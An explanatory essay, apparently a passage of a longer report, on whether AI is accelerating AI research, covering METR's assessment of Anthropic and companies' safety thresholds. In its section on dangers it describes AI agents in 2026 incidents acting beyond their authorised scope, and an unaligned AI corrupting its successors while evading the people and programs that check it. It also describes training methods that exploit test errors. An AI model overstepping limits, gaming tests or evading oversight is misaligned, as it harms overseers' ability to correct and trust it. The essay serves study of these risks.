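Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, also found that competent engineering was not enough. In two case studies, agents did all the engineering on research questions from unpublished papers, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail this way, but they do show why counting completed experiments or lines of code could give a misleading picture of research.

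Smaller loops already run without anyone stepping in. The Chinese review describes AIDE², a system that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successively better versions of itself, with gains on tasks it had not practised. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, which worked on a language model with 30 billion parameters. Over four rounds, the system tried different training techniques, used the results to change how it approached later experiments, and modestly improved the model's scores.

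Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that programs which improve through feedback are decades old, but that automating the research behind a more powerful successor is far harder. The experiments published so far support his view. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

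### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR whose colleagues do not all agree with him, tries to convert one into the other with a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

M is the factor by which code output has risen, β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the factor by which their total output has risen. If they used to spend half their time coding, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The formula assumes AI helps only with coding, which makes the estimate too low. It also assumes new code is worth as much per line as old code, which probably makes the estimate too high.

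The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between coding and the rest of research. Kwa varied σ and found that the result hardly changed.

| σ | How much faster people must code per hour | Share of time spent coding with AI | Total output (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers move their time to other work. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would free a lot of time. When σ is high, they spend most of their day coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code. The two effects nearly cancel for an eightfold rise. At σ = 0, code output could not have more than doubled, so an eightfold rise is some evidence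 against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, provided that people write code only when it is worth their time.

That condition may not hold. Kwa mentions colleagues who use AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks. AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on comparable work when they could use AI. If that factor is 1.83 at Anthropic, and AI helps less with high-stakes code, U falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

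Surveys that ask only about time saved have a similar problem, because people choose different tasks once AI makes them faster. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of an engineer's time. For this reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much longer their tasks would have taken without it.

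Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold gain in their calibration from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, this would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

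Accelerating researchers' work speeds up research as a whole by less, since experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rough rule that the pace of research is proportional to (labour acceleration)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. With computing power held constant, a labour acceleration of 2.83 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take a labour acceleration of about 3.5.

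Outside the laboratories, the gap between code and results is even wider. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. The top figure would fit Kwa's formula if coding made up only about a quarter of the work behind a release, although programmers may also have written a lot of code that was never meant for one. Anthropic reports a bottleneck too, because its staff cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it and have many more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue.

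### Has overall progress sped up?

For most of 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview (the report that accompanies a new model) described the gain as "well short of" a sustained doubling attributable to AI, and as more in engineering than in judgement. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company's August risk report still put the gain below a factor of two, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

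Epoch AI's index also showed little sign of a change in the pace of progress. According to its September 2026 figures, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. That rate stayed steady while Claude went from writing almost none of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. Anyone who expected automation on that scale to transform the pace of AI could reasonably have concluded that it had not.

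The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main evidence they could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on that index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

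METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but would not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, which fits the arithmetic of the automation index.

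Employees' own estimates were much higher than the index. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. By Greenblatt's rule, a real twelvefold gain would make research almost four times as fast, even with no extra computing power. Either the employees overestimate how much AI helps, or they are thinking of particular tasks rather than everything research requires.

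METR's finding need not contradict the Opus 5.5 card, because the two concern different quantities. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. The uncertainty is easily wide enough to include a doubling due to AI, though, and some at METR think Anthropic has reached that point. Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, reads the report that way. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

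The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 may determine whether a company rule applies, but AI is improving at almost the same speed either way.

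The steady public index is harder to reconcile with METR's result. METR had scores for three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the acceleration appears only when such models are included. Another explanation, suggested by Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* when Mythos Preview came out, is that Anthropic may optimise more for its own internal tests, so its scores are higher than Epoch AI's. Both could be true, and a company could also speed up without moving the industry's frontier very much. Until outsiders can test the unreleased models, they cannot tell how much each explanation contributes.

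Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

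Salvaggio, who describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic, points to the company's stock-market listing later that month. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for its work, but that the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models. Anthropic's commercial incentives are mixed, because rapid progress may attract investors but a doubling also obliges the company, under its own rules, to have stronger security and monitoring in place. METR's estimate is the best available and deserves more weight than Anthropic's polls, but it is a judgement whose main grounds are secret.

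Even if the pace did double, that would not pass the acceleration test, and Anthropic's hardware was not fixed, since the company used more computing power as the year went on. Rodriguez describes the plotted scores as a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. We would expect a single increase like this if AI took over a large block of the work and then no more. In an intelligence explosion, the line would keep getting steeper. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months and sees a significant risk of still faster acceleration, though it says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

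### What measurements would settle it

Researchers could test the self-improvement loop by repeating, on a larger scale, the comparison that Zhang, Hu and colleagues made with the Darwin Gödel Machine. One group of agents would use last year's model and another this year's, and each would try to train a better small model with the same chips and in the same number of weeks. If the newer agents' advantage grew from one generation to the next, improvements in AI would be helping to produce further improvements.

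*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes indicators of the share of work that AI does, including how researchers spend their time and how much of the research budget goes on computing instead of people. Time records would be especially useful. Kwa's model implies that Anthropic's researchers spend 17% of their time coding if σ is 0.5 and 83% if σ is 2, so the company could narrow the range by checking which figure is closer to the truth. Tadepalli had to infer the share of automated tasks from METR's time horizons, and a public breakdown of the automation index by type of task would be a more direct source. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories publish similar figures.

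Measuring the overall rate requires different evidence. Laboratories would have to let outsiders run the same tests on every model, including unreleased ones, and report computing power and staff numbers alongside the scores. The tests must also be hard enough to measure further gains, and Anthropic's most concrete tests no longer are. The clearest way to isolate AI's effect would be an experiment that gave it to some researchers and withheld it from others, but METR could not run one with developers because they were too reluctant to work without AI. Participants might be more willing to give up only the newest model. That experiment would also better address the disputed question of how much each new model helps in building the next.

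## Which dangers depend on strong AI

A runaway loop without strong AI could still do a great deal of harm, though not every kind people expect from an intelligence explosion. Some dangers require only fast progress, while others require a machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks, or an agent with a goal that persists after its assigned job ends. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against conflating such claims. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that it could cause extinction, because each further step, such as a failure to recover, needs its own argument.

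### What speed alone can do

Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them, which includes technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's efforts to understand and respond. This danger doesn't depend on strong AI or on an agent.

The solver might make this problem worse than a broader machine would, because it could help only with the parts of safety research for which somebody had written a score. A computer can time a training run, but it cannot score whether a company has thought carefully enough, or whether a model will behave well in situations that nobody has tested. Strong AI could help with both of these questions.

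Biology has a similar imbalance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. Computer security may be more balanced, since attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI, although organisations can be slow to install fixes.

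Ord also expects larger jumps in capability between releases, which would leave society less chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. If a company releases a model every six months and progress becomes four times as fast, each release will bring what used to be two years of progress. Releasing a model every six weeks would keep the jumps small, but banks and courts would not discover the problems four times as fast.

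Faster progress also widens the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. If efficiency doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead has software about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If efficiency doubles every month, the same lead makes it eight times as efficient. What the leader can do with this advantage depends on the field. Better school timetables would give it little power over rivals, but finding security flaws might give it much more, and a computer can check whether an attack works. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that the prospect of this might tempt rivals to strike or threaten first. A conflict could therefore start before an intelligence explosion, or even if one were impossible.

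Ord's remaining reason does require an agent. A single unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it works for, might deliberately corrupt every later system. It would need a goal that outlasts its current task, enough skill to influence how its successors turn out, and a way to get its changes past the people and programs that check them. This combination is demanding, but it falls short of strong AI because it requires no ability in medicine or law.

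The solver could not do this, because its job ends when it returns an answer. It could still pass on a fault by accident. If an early version finds a training method that scores well by exploiting an error in the test, every system trained that way may inherit the fault. An accidental fault does not change when people start looking for it, so it should be easier to find than sabotage. This advantage shrinks if people add inspection results to the score. The loop then keeps whatever passes inspection, including faults the inspection misses, so it can end up hiding faults even though no part of it intends to deceive.

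### What people could do with AI services

Drexler thinks general agents are unnecessary, but he does not think a world without them would be safe. His *Reframing Superintelligence* lists the risks of powerful AI services, which could empower bad actors, enable disruptive uses, produce seductive and addictive products, and make dangerous agents easier to build.

The danger of misuse is almost as great with the solver as with strong AI. The solver would treat a request to find flaws in a bank's software like any other problem. If a program scores chemicals by how poisonous they are, a drug company can ask the solver for the chemical with the lowest score, and somebody else can ask for the one with the highest. To refuse the second request, the solver would have to work out what the answer was for, which takes knowledge of the world outside the problem. The solver is too narrow to have that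 safeguard, so people would have to control who could use it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can cause severe harm by misusing systems with little autonomy.

Designing addictive products is also well suited to the solver, because the minutes people spend in an app are easy to count. The solver would search for whatever design kept people scrolling if it were asked to maximise those minutes.

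The broader the solver's abilities, the more disruption it could cause. A solver that wrote and tested code could put programmers out of work, but it would be less able to replace nurses and teachers, because much of their work has no score that a machine can check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI able to "meaningfully substitute for human research labour" would compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development, in fields far beyond AI, into years or months. A solver that transformed AI software but could not run a biology laboratory would bring fewer of the problems caused by such rapid development, and fewer of the medical advances.

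The supply of training data may make progress uneven in this way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can make up for the shortage by generating their own attempts and learning from the ones that succeed. Biology may need slower and more expensive feedback from real experiments. AI might then become superhuman in computer security and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond to the broader dangers but not to the cyberattacks.

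The last of Drexler's risks matters most for a program that is only a tool. For example, somebody could ask the solver for the trading program that makes the most money in a simulated market. The best answer might well be an agent, and once its owner connected it to a real market, it would keep trading long after the solver had stopped. Drexler also expects AI services to help reduce the risks from such agents, so people defending against them could use the same tools as the people building them.

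| Danger | What it requires | If the solver never becomes strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work and deliberation fall behind (Ord) | Fast progress | Remains, and may be worse |
| Larger jumps between releases (Ord) | Fast progress | Remains in the fields that the solver improves |
| The leader's advantage grows (Ord) | Fast progress in a field that brings power | Remains, for example in cyberattacks |
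| One AI deliberately corrupts its successors (Ord) | An agent with a lasting goal and skill in AI research | The solver can only pass on faults by accident |
| Misuse (Drexler) | A capable system and a person with a harmful aim | Remains |
| Addictive products (Drexler) | A capable system and a score such as time spent | Remains |
| Disruption (Drexler) | More breadth for wider disruption | Remains in part |
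| Dangerous agents become easier to build (Drexler) | Skill in AI development | Remains |
| Machines replace people throughout the economy and government | Breadth close to strong AI | Remains only if other systems supply the breadth |

The danger in the bottom row depends most on strong AI. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can limit the dictator's power by refusing to cooperate. Machines could remove that limit only if they could do most of those jobs. They wouldn't need goals of their own, since they could follow the dictator's.

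People could also lose their influence permanently if they gradually handed over more decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that if institutions connect limited systems to enough important decisions, control can become inadequate even if AI doesn't surpass people in every area. But delegation alone would not make the loss permanent, because people may keep the power to take the decisions back. The solver could conceivably contribute to a catastrophe too, but people would have to supply the aim and much of the breadth.

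### Is a solver without agency safer?

A program that returns an answer and stops has no reason to resist being switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by autonomous AI include capability, autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and strategic competence. Of these, the solver by itself has only capability, and only for problems whose answers can be scored. Its mistakes also take effect only when somebody acts on them, which gives people a chance to notice them first.

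Drexler adds that safety need not slow the research. He distinguishes taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that people can guide and monitor it from outside the central loop. For example, a laboratory could let programs test thousands of training rules overnight, and its researchers could decide in the morning which to use.

However, much of this safety comes from how people use the solver. A company could put it inside simple software that requests the next step, carries it out, and repeats the process. The combined system would be an agent, even though the solver had not changed.

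Something like this has happened with language models, whether or not competition made it inevitable. Companies once sold these systems as assistants and now deploy them to carry out long tasks on their own. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that research staff at leading companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and that OpenAI uses agents that run code to help train, evaluate and secure its future models.

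In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. None of these agents was strong AI. An agent can overstep its limits without having a goal of its own, because more access or resources may help with the task people gave it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites one of the incidents among the reasons for strengthening the company's monitoring, alignment and containment safeguards at every stage of training.

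Oversight from outside the loop also depends on people who still understand the research. As they do less of it, they may lose the expertise needed to spot a fault, even if every program in the loop is a tool. The solver is probably still safer than an equally capable agent, but how much safer depends on the people around it, who could quickly give up that advantage.

### What sets off a safety policy

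Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. Neither requires strong AI.

Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, which its policy described as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.1 of the policy, the company clarified that it means progress in the overall capabilities of AI (Anthropic, 2026). The distinction matters because researchers' productivity can double without doubling the pace of research. The policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026.

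Anthropic's earlier thresholds were based more directly on what a model could do. From March 2025 it had one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically speeding up the growth of AI. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but said confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A threshold based on the rate of progress avoids having to define an entry-level researcher but requires working out how much of the progress is due to AI.

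OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, tracks self-improvement because it could create new challenges for human control. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The upper threshold, Critical, is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by either being a superhuman research scientist or producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

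None of these thresholds requires a general definition of intelligence, though "superhuman research scientist" comes closest to requiring one. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing such a system from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The objection is fair, since models are already far better than skilled people at speeding up training code.

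The thresholds based on speed are hard to apply for a different reason, because we must decide how much progress at a new level counts as two years' worth or as a generation. That requires a scale of capability, and different scales can give different answers.

A solver without goals could cross Anthropic's threshold just by finding enough good training methods, so the threshold covers the dangers that come from speed. It is less relevant to sabotage, because a misaligned agent could corrupt its successors at an ordinary pace. Crossing the threshold requires only one doubling, not continuing acceleration.

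A company's response to reaching a threshold matters as much as where the threshold is set. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list that covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy. OpenAI's framework, according to the critique of it, never defines the safeguards needed at the Critical level. The critique also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an external evaluator, while several outside bodies had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. A company should not be the only one to decide whether a threshold has been crossed, because it can lose months of work by declaring that it has.

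These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, which slows research. Ord mentions other possible restrictions, including limits on how much capability may increase each month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on certain methods of self-improvement. A monthly limit would also need a scale for measuring capability.

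### A warning to governments

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper cited above, drew attention partly because of its signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the signatories from AI companies signed in a personal capacity.

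The paper claims that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. One company's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The paper bases this estimate on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In a research benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to one working day, which implies a workforce of about 20 million. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's models.

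The paper calculates that progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half once AI does all the research. This assumes that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The underlying estimates of returns to research range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI, but the uncertainty ranges for two of them include values below 1, the threshold above which progress accelerates.

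The calculation also sets λ, the exponent on research labour, at 1.4, above the usual maximum of 1 in Jones's equation. With λ at 1 and the same returns to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but both figures assume that no shortage of computing power or data slows progress. The paper calls its evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accepts Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is not yet strong enough for an explosion.

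The paper groups the dangers into AI capabilities that grow faster than society can adapt, loss of human oversight, and the erosion of checks on power. It first recommends that governments find out what is happening inside the AI companies. Governments could require standard reports on how much research AI does and how fast models improve, and station outside auditors in the laboratories, as American regulators do at nuclear power plants.

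The paper also proposes that governments develop ways to control the pace, including safety conditions for continued development, limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and procedures for pausing particular research in data centres. It recommends preparing for the effects with emergency plans, war games and better medical defences. Much of this would take years to set up, so the paper recommends that governments begin before an explosion starts. It also notes that a government could abuse its power over the pace, for example by slowing down every company except a favoured one.

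The day before the paper appeared, Naam argued that no explosion is imminent. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he comes across is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to stop an explosion. He has grown sceptical that this is the right discussion to have.

Sorting the dangers this way gives Smith's doubt some support. Misuse and agents that exceed their authority can occur without an intelligence explosion, so a government that waited for evidence of one would act too late on both. In *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*, Kumari reports Pachocki's similar point that a model can have serious consequences without outperforming people at every task.

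*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: that AI will soon automate and speed up AI research, that superintelligence will quickly follow, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Someone who accepts only the first has good reason to worry that safety work will fall behind, but much less reason to expect machines to replace whole governments.

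The reports and outside auditors that the paper proposes would help with misuse and runaway agents even if progress never accelerated, and they would cost little compared with the research they cover. The proposed limits on the pace of progress have a larger downside because they would also delay medical cures and other benefits, and the case for them depends much more on how likely an intelligence explosion is. The reports would supply much of the evidence on that likelihood.
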